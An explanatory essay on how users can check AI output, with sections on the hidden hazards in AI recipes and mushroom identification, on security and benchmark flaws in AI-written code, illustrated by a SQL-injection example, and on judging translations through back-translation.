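According to Wei, a layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram works. They can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site protects users' passwords. Photo loading and password protection are separate checkable properties (ways an output can be right or wrong), and they belong to different classes. A user who sorts whole tasks into easy and hard to check may see that the photos load and assume that the passwords are protected too.

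Documents have the same mixture of properties. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that documents will come with a checklist completed by several AI models. His example has separate lines for factual accuracy, logical consistency, the novelty of the central idea and readability. Readers can judge readability for themselves, but they need sources to check the facts and someone who knows the field to tell them whether the idea is new.

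Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a one-page summary of a 60-page lease and doesn't read the lease. The tenant can see whether the summary is clear and consistent. If it says the rent rises by 4% a year, the tenant can find the clause in seconds by searching the lease for "4%". But if the summary leaves out a clause that charges three months' rent for moving out early, the tenant won't find it unless they think to search for it. To be sure that nothing important is missing, the tenant would have to read all 60 pages, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

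A user can do both checks by reading the same document, but one takes seconds and the other takes hours. As with the exam timetable, the user can confirm a statement from one passage but has to read the whole document to be sure that nothing is missing. The user would need a lawyer to check whether a court would enforce the clause on moving out.

A computer-checked proof also has properties that only people can check. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Users can test the steps of Anthropic's formal proof without risk to anyone by running the proof-checking program again. But the program can only confirm that the steps prove the formal statement at the top of the file, so a person still has to confirm that this statement correctly expresses Fermat's Last Theorem.

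Some mistakes in a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem would be found even if nobody read it. If the statement allowed *a* to be zero, it would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Any attempt to prove it would then fail. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous. If the statement said "for some *n* greater than 2" instead of "for every *n* greater than 2", the program would correctly accept a short proof of the case where *n* is 4, which Fermat proved.

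The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short and involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a mathematician who reads the formal language can quickly rule out such slips. Other theorems depend on long chains of definitions, and a slip in any of them can change what the theorem says. Formal checking of software has the same difficulty. Wentworth argues that stating formally what a program should do takes at least as much work as writing the program. He adds that he often doesn't understand what he wants well enough to state it formally.

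### Other ways of sorting tasks

Cook's post on hallucinations places tasks on a graph by how much harm an error would do and how much effort checking takes. Both are usually low for image generation, because looking at an image is enough to check it. Code could be anywhere on the graph. An experienced programmer can fairly easily find errors in code they could have written themselves, but a non-programmer shouldn't generate code for a safety-critical system.

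Cook's graph includes how serious an error would be, which the six classes leave out. A user can discover a wrong thesis title or a wrong drug dose by looking it up, but only the wrong dose is likely to injure someone. A user needs to know both how an error would come to light and how much it would matter. However, the graph gives each task only one position for checking. An image of a climbing knot can look fine and still show a knot that slips, so checking that an output looks all right is enough only when appearance is all that matters.

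Cook also describes listening to an AI-narrated book with pronunciation errors that the producer hadn't fixed. Anyone could have caught them by listening to the recording, but either nobody checked or nobody acted on what they heard.

In *How can we tell when AI is actually the right tool*, the British civic technology charity mySociety uses a grid to compare the effort of checking AI output with the effort of doing the work without AI. It sees the greatest benefit where the work takes a lot of effort and checking takes little. Where the reverse is true, it recommends having a person do the work, partly because people check their work as they produce it. The grid puts summaries among the tasks that are easy to check, which is reasonable for someone summarising a meeting they attended, but not for the tenant who hasn't read the lease.

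When a task takes a lot of effort both to do and to check, mySociety recommends breaking the check into smaller parts. It did this when it used AI to collect the membership lists of parliamentary groups from dozens of websites. The charity had worried that a model would invent members, so it wrote code to test whether each name appeared on the relevant site. This catches invented names, but not members the model has left out. To find those, someone would need to compare the whole list with the site.

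Mochen Yang's *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) also compares the effort of checking a task with the effort of doing it, but sets aside tasks with no objective standard. Yang counts code, mathematics and web search as taking little effort to check. For web search, Yang suggests clicking the link, but that shows only that the page exists. Yang argues that translation takes a lot of effort to check because a checker would have to translate the text again. But a person who reads both languages can often spot a bad sentence faster than they could write a good one.

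Another of Yang's examples of tasks that take a lot of work to check is finding one number in each of a million PDF files. Each look-up is simple, but at two minutes each, checking them all would take more than 33,000 hours. The user could instead check a random sample to estimate the error rate. Yang also doubts that having a second AI model check the output adds much credibility when checking is almost as hard as doing the task, since the second model faces nearly the same problem as the first.

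Calling all such tasks "expensive to check" hides differences in what would help. A user can hire a translator or pay people to open PDF files, but can't pay to learn next year's sales today or to make readers agree about a poem.

The table applies the six classes to recipes, code, translations and claims about people, for a user who cooks and has internet access but can't program or read the language of the translation. Some of the answers would be different for other users. For instance, a bilingual user could check the meaning of a translation by inspection.

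| Output | Property | How an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | The steps use every ingredient on the list | Inspection |
| Recipe | The stew has the right amount of salt | Harmless test |
| Recipe | The leftovers keep safely for as long as the recipe says | Look-up |
| Recipe | Nothing in it triggers an allergy that nobody knows the guest has | Late discovery |
| Code | The program gives the right total for a sum the user has worked out by hand | Harmless test |
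| Code | The program has no security holes | Outside skill |
| Code | The program still works after next year's update to the operating system | Late discovery |
| Translation | Prices and phone numbers match the original | Inspection |
| Translation | The sentences mean the same as the original | Outside skill |
| Translation | A translated poem is as beautiful as the original | No settled answer |
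| Claim about a person | The title and year of a published thesis are right | Look-up |
| Claim about a person | A job applicant will do well in the post | Late discovery |
| Claim about a person | A person now dead made a certain remark in private, with no surviving witness or record | No settled answer |

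## Recipes and household instructions

Recipes seem like the easiest AI output to check, because the cook can read the steps before starting, watch the food as it cooks and taste it before serving. In 2022, the food site Tasty baked one chocolate cake from a recipe by GPT-3, an early language model, and another from a professional food writer's recipe. Michigan Public's *AI can generate recipes that can be deadly* (2024) reports that the AI cake baked properly but lost the blind tasting because it was sweeter and drier. A cook who gets a recipe like that wastes some ingredients and an afternoon, and can use less sugar next time.

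Food writers test their recipes repeatedly before publishing them. The family behind the blog The Woks of Life, for example, tests a recipe up to 40 times. Nobody has tested a recipe that a chatbot has just written, so the first person to cook it is the tester. This is tolerable for flavour and texture, but food that tastes right can still make people ill.

### Hazards the cook can't taste

Some hidden hazards are easy to check for with the right instrument. A food thermometer shows in seconds whether the middle of a chicken has reached 74 °C (165 °F), the temperature in US guidance. But the cook must get that temperature from a source other than the recipe. If an AI recipe gives 60 °C, a matching thermometer reading shows only that the cook has followed the recipe.

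A cook can check a recipe for allergens by reading the packets and asking the guests. For cleaning products, users can read the warnings on the labels. Testing a mixture by making it is unsafe, because anyone standing over the bucket will breathe in any gas it gives off.

Tasting home-canned food is not a safe way to check it. The toxin that causes botulism, a paralysing and sometimes fatal illness, can't be seen, smelled or tasted, and the US CDC's *Home-Canned Foods* warns that even a small taste can kill. The guide recommends pressure canning as the only method for low-acid foods such as vegetables and meat, and advises against electric multi-cookers, including those with a "canning" button. A bulging or leaking jar is a reason to throw the food away, but food in a sound jar can still be unsafe. For low-acid foods, a precaution can partly replace a check, since at low altitude, boiling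 home-canned vegetables for ten minutes before eating destroys the toxin.

### Garlic in oil, line by line

A recipe for garlic preserved in oil, a popular homemade gift, can sound sensible at every step and still be dangerous. Nummer, Schaffner and colleagues (2011), in *Current Food Safety Issues of Home-prepared Vegetables and Herbs Stored in Oil*, explain that garlic often carries spores of the bacterium that makes botulism toxin. The bacterium grows where there is moisture, little acid and no air, and garlic under oil provides all three conditions. In 1985, 37 people got botulism from a restaurant's garlic in oil.

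Suppose a chatbot gives a cook the seven instructions below. The last two columns describe what happens if the cook doesn't look anything up.

| Instruction | What would show it to be wrong | When the cook would find out | Cost of finding out this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chop two heads of garlic into a small jar | The garlic doesn't fit | At once | A bigger jar |
| Warm the garlic in the oil for ten minutes, without browning it | Brown garlic, if the heat is too high; food-safety guidance, if it is too low to kill spores | Within minutes for burning; after eating for spores | Some garlic and oil, or a serious illness |
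| Stir in a tablespoon of lemon juice to preserve it | A tested recipe that uses a different acid | After eating | A serious illness |
| Make sure the oil covers the garlic | An explanation of how the bacterium grows | After eating | A serious illness |
| Leave the jar on the counter for a week | Guidance on storage | After eating | A serious illness |
| Then keep it in the fridge for up to a month | Guidance on storage | After eating | A serious illness |
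| Throw it away if it looks cloudy or smells bad | The fact that the toxin has no look or smell | After eating | A serious illness |

The cook can easily see whether the oil covers the garlic, but covering it well keeps out air, and the toxin can form without air. The last instruction is worse than no advice because it gives the cook a safety check that can't detect the toxin.

A single look-up would expose most of these faults. The CDC advises refrigerating homemade garlic oil and throwing it away after four days. The University of Georgia's extension service gives a laboratory-tested method for oil that can stay at room temperature. The cook soaks two-thirds of a cup of chopped garlic for 24 hours in two cups of water with a tablespoon of citric acid, then drains it and adds the oil. The service warns against using lemon juice or vinegar instead, because nobody has tested them in this method.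 Without the acid soak, the oil must be refrigerated and thrown away after four days, even if the cook first heated it to 82 °C (180 °F).

Reading those two pages takes a few minutes, but a cook who thinks only about the flavour of garlic oil has no reason to open them. In Lijo's model of checking, a user who believes the error rate is close to zero spends no time on a check, however quick it would be. Past success encourages the same belief. The CDC counted only 18 cases of foodborne botulism in the United States in 2018, none traced to infused oil, according to the food-safety website Eat Or Toss. A cook could therefore use an unsafe recipe for years without falling ill. Even after thirty batches without harm, the risk per batch could still be nearly one in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level.

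Official advice has not always been consistent. Nummer and colleagues compared five publications from university advice services and found that the recommended time in the fridge ranged from three days to three weeks. They recommended four days, or freezing. The fridge also has to be cold enough. In a study they cite of 939 American home fridges, 27% were warmer than 5 °C. A cook who looks up the advice online also needs a thermometer to check the fridge.

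Something close to this example reportedly happened in 2024. According to NEWS.am's *Why you can't blindly trust AI*, a user followed garlic-oil instructions from Google's Gemini and noticed small bubbles rising in the jar after three or four days. The user thought they were part of the process and didn't search for an explanation until day seven. The story rests on an anonymous post, and there is no sign that anyone tested the oil for toxin. If it is true, the user was lucky to see bubbles, because some strains of the bacterium usually cause no obvious spoilage. When journalists later asked ChatGPT how to make garlic oil without heat, it advised against doing so, according to Basic Tutorials. Asking a second chatbot might have made the user suspicious sooner, but one good answer is little evidence that it usually would.

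### Errors people noticed and errors they swallowed

The best-known AI kitchen mistakes were easy to spot. In 2023, a user asked a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner for a recipe with water, bleach and ammonia. The planner suggested an "aromatic water mix" that would have given off toxic gas. In 2024, Google's AI search summaries recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick, apparently based on an old Reddit joke. Both answers spread widely because most readers could see what was wrong with them. People have no reason to share an error that looks like ordinary advice, so these well-known examples are a poor guide to which mistakes hurt people.

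*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a less obvious mistake. A 60-year-old man who had studied nutrition at college wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt, which is sodium chloride, with sodium bromide he had bought online. Three months later, he went to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the normal maximum.

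The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody knows exactly what it contained. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so looking up that claim alone could have confirmed it. The man needed to check whether sodium bromide was safe to eat.

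His symptoms appeared late and were hard to interpret. He had noticed acne, tiredness, insomnia and thirst, which have many causes. Even the hospital's first blood test was misleading, because bromide made his chloride level look too high.

When asked about the case, OpenAI pointed to its terms of use, under which users should not treat its output as their only source of truth (Live Science, *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*). After a mushroom poisoning that users blamed on Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, an executive likewise said that AI answers on personal safety were for reference only (董, 2026, *AI辨菇，当心一键中毒*, "AI mushroom identification: beware of one-click poisoning"). Such statements leave the checking to users, some of whom have no way to do it.

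### Mushrooms

Most users can't check an AI's identification of a wild mushroom at all. The health department in Victoria, Australia, says no home test separates edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, according to *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*. A photo may also leave out evidence an expert would need, such as the sac at the base of a death cap's stem.

In the summer of 2026, a family of three from Wuhan picked mushrooms in the hills outside the city. The parents said they had years of experience, but they also used an AI tool to check their judgment. The tool gave no warning, which gave them a false reason to trust that judgment, and all three fell ill after eating the mushrooms. 人民日报健康客户端's *一家三口AI识菇中毒* (2026) ("Family of three poisoned after AI mushroom identification") reports that the child needed intensive care, with a blood marker of liver damage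 at more than 100 times its normal level.

The effects of the deadliest mushrooms are also easy to misread. Vomiting and diarrhoea usually start 6 to 12 hours after the meal and may then stop for a day or two, so the patient seems to recover while the toxin damages the liver. Cooking doesn't destroy the toxin. The medical review *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* warns that false reassurance from a recognition app can delay treatment as well as encourage people to eat the mushroom. Yang reports in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* (2026) that French poison specialists suspect AI identification is behind a jump in cases in autumn 2026, but their suspicion doesn't show how many of those patients had relied on AI.

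Better figures on how often the models themselves are wrong come from the software company Quesma, which tested 2026 models on 1,040 photos of 55 mushroom species from a Danish collection with expert-verified labels. Each model had to name the five most likely species and could add nothing else. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, with a correct first guess for 64% of the photos. It and its successor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, still named an edible species for about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms, and one smaller model, Qwen3.8 27B, did so for more than a third. Some species were much harder than average to identify. For photos of the deadly fool's funnel, models named an edible mushroom in 49% of answers and the right species in only 30%.

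That format left no room for warnings, so Quesma ran a second test in which nine models could answer freely. Each saw 360 photos of 19 poisonous species, for 3,240 answers in total. Only one answer gave an edible species without any warning, when Gemini 3.8 Flash mistook a deadly brown roll-rim for a shiitake. This is a large improvement for people who read the whole answer, but an app that shows only the species name would leave out the warnings.

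However, models also attach warnings to correct identifications, so a forager can learn from a warning that the answer needs checking, but not whether it is wrong. A request for more evidence, such as a photo of the underside, is sometimes more informative. Gemini 3.8 Flash made such requests in 32% of cases when its guess was right and 81% when it was wrong. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 88% and 100%. Astra's more frequent requests are safer for foragers but less useful for distinguishing right guesses from wrong ones.

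### Ordinary food advice

Many people now use AI for more ordinary food questions. *Cooking Up Risks* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 47% of respondents were comfortable using AI to plan meals. The paper studies whether models refuse deliberately harmful requests about food, so it provides little evidence about how often an honest question about canning gets a dangerous answer.

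*Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* tested something closer to ordinary use, putting 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets to five chatbots. Their 290 answers were broadly useful, but each chatbot produced some potentially harmful content. The chatbots differed clearly in accuracy and readability, but the differences in safety between any two of them could have been due to chance. A user who switches to a more accurate or more readable chatbot therefore can't assume that its advice is safer. It is often hard to recognise when a routine question has become a medical one, as when a person in a vulnerable group asks about cutting out a food.

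### VArify

Experts who check food claims professionally can also miss errors when they read the answer before the evidence. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) watched five graduate students, two of them food scientists, use a chatbot that the researchers had set to introduce errors. The chatbot displayed its evidence in tables beside the answer. Participants tended to read the answer and then search the tables for matching evidence. One food scientist skipped checking when the answer was what they expected.

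Lee and colleagues then built VArify, which shows the evidence first. It draws on FoodAtlas, a database of links between foods, chemicals and diseases extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. A language model splits the user's question into smaller ones and searches the database for evidence. The user sees a summary of the evidence and must tick a box confirming they have reviewed it before the answer appears. A diagram traces the path from each food through a chemical to a disease. The user can open the source sentence behind a link, correct a faulty search and rerun the question.

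Six food-science researchers tried VArify on three questions each. One doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric. The source showed that scientists had injected the curcumin into the berries as an experimental treatment. The same participant traced a thin answer about heart disease to a search for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. Another participant found the delayed answer confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the tick box. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure how many errors people caught, so it can't show that VArify makes checking more accurate or faster.

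The participant who questioned the blueberry claim knew enough to find it odd. Lee and colleagues point out that when a fact is missing from both the retrieved evidence and the user's knowledge, the user gets no sign from the tool that anything is missing. For example, if a home cook asked how to flavour oil with garlic and the search returned papers on flavour but none on botulism, the cook could check every source and still leave the oil at room temperature, unaware that this risks botulism.

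## Computer code

Running AI-written code on a copy of the data is usually a harmless test, but one run shows only what the code does with one input. Code can also fail in ways that ordinary use never reveals, so it helps to check separately whether the code runs, whether it does what the user asked, whether it is secure, and whether other people can maintain it.

### Four properties of a program

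Anyone can see whether a program runs, because one with a missing file or a misspelt name usually stops with an error message. A type checker finds some of these faults without running the program. It also reports places where one part of the code passes another the wrong kind of data, such as a word where a number belongs.

Programmers mostly use tests to check whether code does what the user asked. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the answer the test's writer expects. A formal proof covers every possible input, but, as with formal theorems, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the user wants.

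Security is harder to test because an attacker chooses the input. A program can work correctly for ordinary users for years and still be compromised by one unusual line of text. Code is maintainable if a programmer can later understand it and change it without breaking it. The main check is review, in which another programmer reads a change before the project accepts it.

| Property | Main checks | What they cost | What they can miss |
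|---|---|---|---|
| It runs | Starting the program; a type checker | Seconds | Crashes on inputs or machines nobody tried |
| It does what the user asked | Trying it by hand; tests; formal proof | Seconds to run a test and longer to write one; often weeks of expert work for a proof | Cases nobody tested; wishes nobody wrote down |
| It is secure | Automatic scanners; expert review; attempted break-ins | Minutes for a scanner; hours or days for an expert | New kinds of attack; protections that are absent altogether |
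| Others can maintain it | Review by someone who knows the project | Minutes to hours of a scarce person's time | Problems that appear only with later changes |

### A login function that passes its tests

Suppose a user asks an AI for a function that lets registered members into a website, and gets this:

```python
def login(email, password):
    query = ("SELECT id FROM users WHERE email = '" + email +
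             "' AND password = '" + scramble(password) + "'")
    return database.find(query) is not None
```

The site stores passwords in scrambled form. The function searches the database for a member whose email and scrambled password both match, and lets the visitor in if it finds one. The AI also supplies the first four tests in the table below, and the fifth row is an attack.

| Email typed | Password typed | Right result | Actual result |
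|---|---|---|---|
| `ana@example.com` | Ana's password | Let in | Let in |
| `ana@example.com` | A wrong password | Refuse | Refuse |
| `nobody@example.com` | Anything | Refuse | Refuse |
| `ana@example.com` | Nothing | Refuse | Refuse |
| `ana@example.com' -- ` | Anything | Refuse | Let in |

In the attack, the quotation mark after ".com" ends the email early. The two hyphens then make the database ignore the rest of the line, which contains the password check. The database finds Ana by her email alone, so the attacker gets into her account. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the query. The standard fix is to send the email to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats it as an instruction.

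This function passes a type checker because the email box contains text, as it should. A security scanner would probably flag it, because joining typed text to a database command is a well-known danger sign. The function also sets no limit on wrong guesses, so an attacker who can make a thousand a second could try the ten thousand most common passwords in ten seconds. This second hole is harder to find because it is a missing protection rather than a faulty line, like the clause missing from the summary of a lease.

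### Tests depend on their writers

A fifth test with the attacker's email would run in a fraction of a second, but only someone who already knew about the attack would write it. So a user who relies on tests instead of reading the code has to judge whether the tests cover enough, which takes much of the same knowledge.

Tests are a weaker check when one AI writes both the code and the tests, because the same misunderstanding can enter both. If a shop owner asks for 10% off orders over £50, the AI may count the delivery charge towards the £50. Its tests will then probably count delivery too, so they will pass even if the owner didn't mean that.

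Experts also find it hard to write fair tests. SWE-bench Verified, for a time a standard measure of AI programming, has 500 problems, each requiring a fix to a real fault reported in one of 12 open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, two sets of tests grade each fix. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, and the second checks that the fix has not broken anything else. To choose the 500 problems, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidates and removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

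Many unfair tests got through anyway. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. One problem was to make a diagram tool show the data types that programmers had noted in their code. The tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the fixes for two others.

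OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model tended to fail, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced that setting. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

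### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, may also reject code that passes the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three SWE-bench projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the fault.

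METR estimated how inconsistent the maintainers were by also having them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. Competent reviewers can evidently disagree about the same code, so whether code has the fourth property is less settled than whether it has the first. The AI systems also had only one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. The newest of these systems dates from late 2025.

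METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, and found a valid change for only 1 of 27 problems. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because a change that fails an unfair test may still be bad. OpenAI's engineers checked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would accept these particular changes.

FrontierCode, a newer benchmark, uses the maintainer's decision as its standard. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argued that correctness had become the minimum expected of AI-written code, and that the question was now whether the code was good. For the current version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They deliberately left some requirements unstated,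 such as reusing the project's existing code or writing tests that catch real bugs, because a good contributor would infer them.

Some of the criteria test whether the AI is thorough. If a user reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar place, the AI should fix both. In the login example, the password reset page might build its database query in the same unsafe way. An AI that repairs only the login function would satisfy the literal request but leave the site open to attack.

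When Cognition published the benchmark in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. The harder standard lowered some models' scores much more than others'. Opus fell from 54.6% on the previous version, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and the others earn a weighted score for the criteria they meet, so 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would accept that share of its changes. Cognition sells its own coding agent. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark's previous version "Not enough info".

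### Working time with AI

The 19% slowdown in METR's 2025 trial, mentioned earlier, is out of date because programmers have since replaced the tools it tested. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Screen recordings showed that developers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, so they didn't use much of what they reviewed.

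Lijo re-analysed the data and found a slowdown of 19% in the typical proportional change per task, or 24% in total hours. Suppose two tasks each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for one and doubles it for the other. The proportional changes cancel out, but the total rises from two hours to two and a half. Times in the trial varied more with AI than without it, which raised the total-hours figure in the same way. Both figures adjust for the AI tasks, which happened to be somewhat longer to begin with. Without that adjustment, total hours increase by 34%.

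Developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so the trial can't show how often AI helped. Lijo calculates that AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The trial also provides a rough measure of the errors developers missed. After another programmer had reviewed the work, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes on corrections when they had used AI and 9.7 minutes when they had not. That difference could be due to chance.

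METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no change (from 38% less to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers the data weak evidence and thinks the real speedup is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

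Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. These estimates deserve some doubt because, according to Lijo, developers in the first trial misjudged their speedup by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew that result well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey.

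AI therefore probably saves experienced developers time today, but how much time it saves and how it affects quality are uncertain. Some participants in the second trial said their finished work differed when they used AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. A developer who saves an hour by writing fewer tests may have shifted some of the work to whoever finds the bugs.

### Judging an app by its screen

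The developers in these trials knew their projects well and could read every line of code. Suppose instead that the treasurer of a running club, who can't program, asks an AI for a membership website. The treasurer logs in with the right password, then tries a wrong one and is refused. The site passes both tests, which are the first two in the table above. The treasurer has no reason to type a quotation mark and two hyphens after an email address, and can't tell from the screen that the site is insecure, because a secure site would look the same.

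The programmer can find the security hole by inspecting the code, but the treasurer would need a skilled person's help. Without that help, the club may learn of the hole only when someone publishes its members' addresses. Most of the harm would then fall on the members, who had no part in deciding to use the site.

The fact that code works is weak evidence that it is secure. In Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, Anthropic's coding agent scored 64.8% for working code but 36.9% for secure code. If both scores cover the same tasks, the agent produced working but insecure code in at least 28% of them. The new model took a median of 1.9 minutes per task, compared with 7.2 for its predecessor, but its code was no more secure. Endor Labs sells security tools, so it benefits from such findings. Still, the result fits the login example, where every check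 a user would naturally make tests whether the code works.

The treasurer can avoid much of the risk without learning to program. The site could use an established login service, which specialists maintain and many other sites use, instead of new code that nobody has reviewed. The treasurer could also pay a programmer to review only the parts that handle passwords and personal data. That costs far less than reviewing the whole site, but someone has to identify those parts correctly.

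### Can AI do the reviewing?

Many programmers would reply that automatic tests and AI reviewers now catch much of what people miss, and that a user who can't read code can ask for such a review. Some evidence supports this. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition used AI agents to audit the tasks, and one agent found a security hole in code that an open-source project was already using. People at Cognition confirmed it and reported it to the maintainers. Human and automatic review together found so many subtle faults that in 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project originally made.

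Human review is also less reliable than it sounds, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human-written changes their projects had accepted. An AI reviewer can be useful without being perfect, particularly for the treasurer, who would often have no review otherwise.

But one security hole is little evidence of how many others the agents missed, and Cognition's figure of 80% doesn't separate what the AI found from what people found. AI reviewers can also be misled about where to look. In Lijo's experiment with financial briefs, a reviewer told that the drafts were reliable often checked nothing. Lijo also cites research by Alexopoulos and colleagues on AI code review, in which misleading descriptions attached to the code made reviewers miss faults. Warning the reviewers didn't solve the problem, but removing the descriptions did. A user who asks for a review would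 therefore do better to submit only the code in a new conversation, leaving out the first AI's claims about how carefully it tested the code.

If the AI's review reports a security hole and gives the exact text to type into the email box, the treasurer can try that text on a copy of the site and see whether it opens Ana's account. The text is a certificate, and using it takes no programming skill. If the AI reports no holes, the treasurer has no text to try.

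## Translation

Most people ask for a translation because they can't read one of the two languages, so they can't compare the result with the original. The host with the Hungarian note can check that it is about the right length and that it includes the guest's name, but can't check much else.

### Fluency and faithfulness

A translation is fluent if it reads as natural, correct text in its own language. It is faithful if it says what the original says, a quality researchers usually call adequacy. Someone who reads Hungarian can judge the note's fluency without seeing the English, but judging its faithfulness requires having both texts and knowing both languages.

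Readers can spot some translation errors without checking the original, but not others. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both from a Seattle children's hospital. In one translation, the "changes in sensation" that families were told to expect after surgery became "changes in poetry". A parent would at least see that something was wrong. Another translation kept a line about the child feeling unwell but dropped the instruction that followed, to take rescue medicine. The remaining sentence read normally, so a parent had little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

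*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) describes the same problem in three commercial models' translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. Experts found that critical errors clustered around rare technical terms for body parts, diseases and substances, often in translations that were otherwise adequate. A reader who doesn't know Greek can't spot these errors, but can at least look up the technical terms first.

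### Four users

| User | Can judge fluency? | Can judge faithfulness? | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual editor | Yes | Yes | Comparing the two texts line by line |
| Writer who knows only the source language | No | No | Translating the result back, or asking a bilingual person |
| Reader who knows only the target language | Yes | No | Looking for sentences that make no sense |
| Two speakers in conversation | Each in their own language | Partly, by asking | Repeating, rephrasing or pointing |

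Readers don't always use the ability shown in the table. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. Visitors saw four short Spanish messages with English translations, two of which were mistranslated, and chose which of two pictures matched each message. One message said the writer had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation began "Write letters and signs", which suggested the picture of a wall of sticky notes instead of the correct one, a decorated floor.

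Visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not fluent mistranslations. Those with none didn't reliably notice even clumsy English, such as "a bristle instrument" for a stringed one. Other English speakers had spotted these faults when the researchers tested the material. Only 63 visitors had no Spanish, so the experiment could have missed a modest ability to notice errors. Xiao and colleagues concluded that these visitors often relied on bad translations because they didn't know what else to do, not because they were confident in them.

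People talking through a translation app have an advantage over readers of translated text, because a confused listener can ask the speaker to repeat or rephrase. But if a translation is clear and wrong, neither person has a reason to ask. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* reports many clinically significant errors in the app's translations of real clinic conversations, though the sample was small. Doctors can catch some of these errors with teach-back, in which the patient explains the instructions in their own words. That explanation goes through the same app, so it is safer to ask the patient to count out tomorrow's tablets.

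### Back-translation

A writer who can't read the translation can have it translated back and compare the two versions in a language they know. To do this with a chatbot, the writer would:

1. Ask for the translation.
2. Paste only the translation into a new conversation and ask for a literal version in the original language. In the old conversation, the model could simply repeat the original.
3. Compare the two versions, looking especially at numbers, names and words such as "not".
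4. Decide whether each difference matters, and whether it arose on the way out or on the way back.

The writer often can't do the last part of step 4. Suppose a nurse who speaks only English checks three Spanish medicine instructions this way.

| English original | Spanish translation | What a Spanish reader understands | Back-translation | What the nurse concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take with alcohol | Tome con alcohol | Take with alcohol | Take with alcohol | There is an error (correct) |
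| Take once a day | Tome once al día | Take eleven a day | Take once a day | All is well (wrong) |
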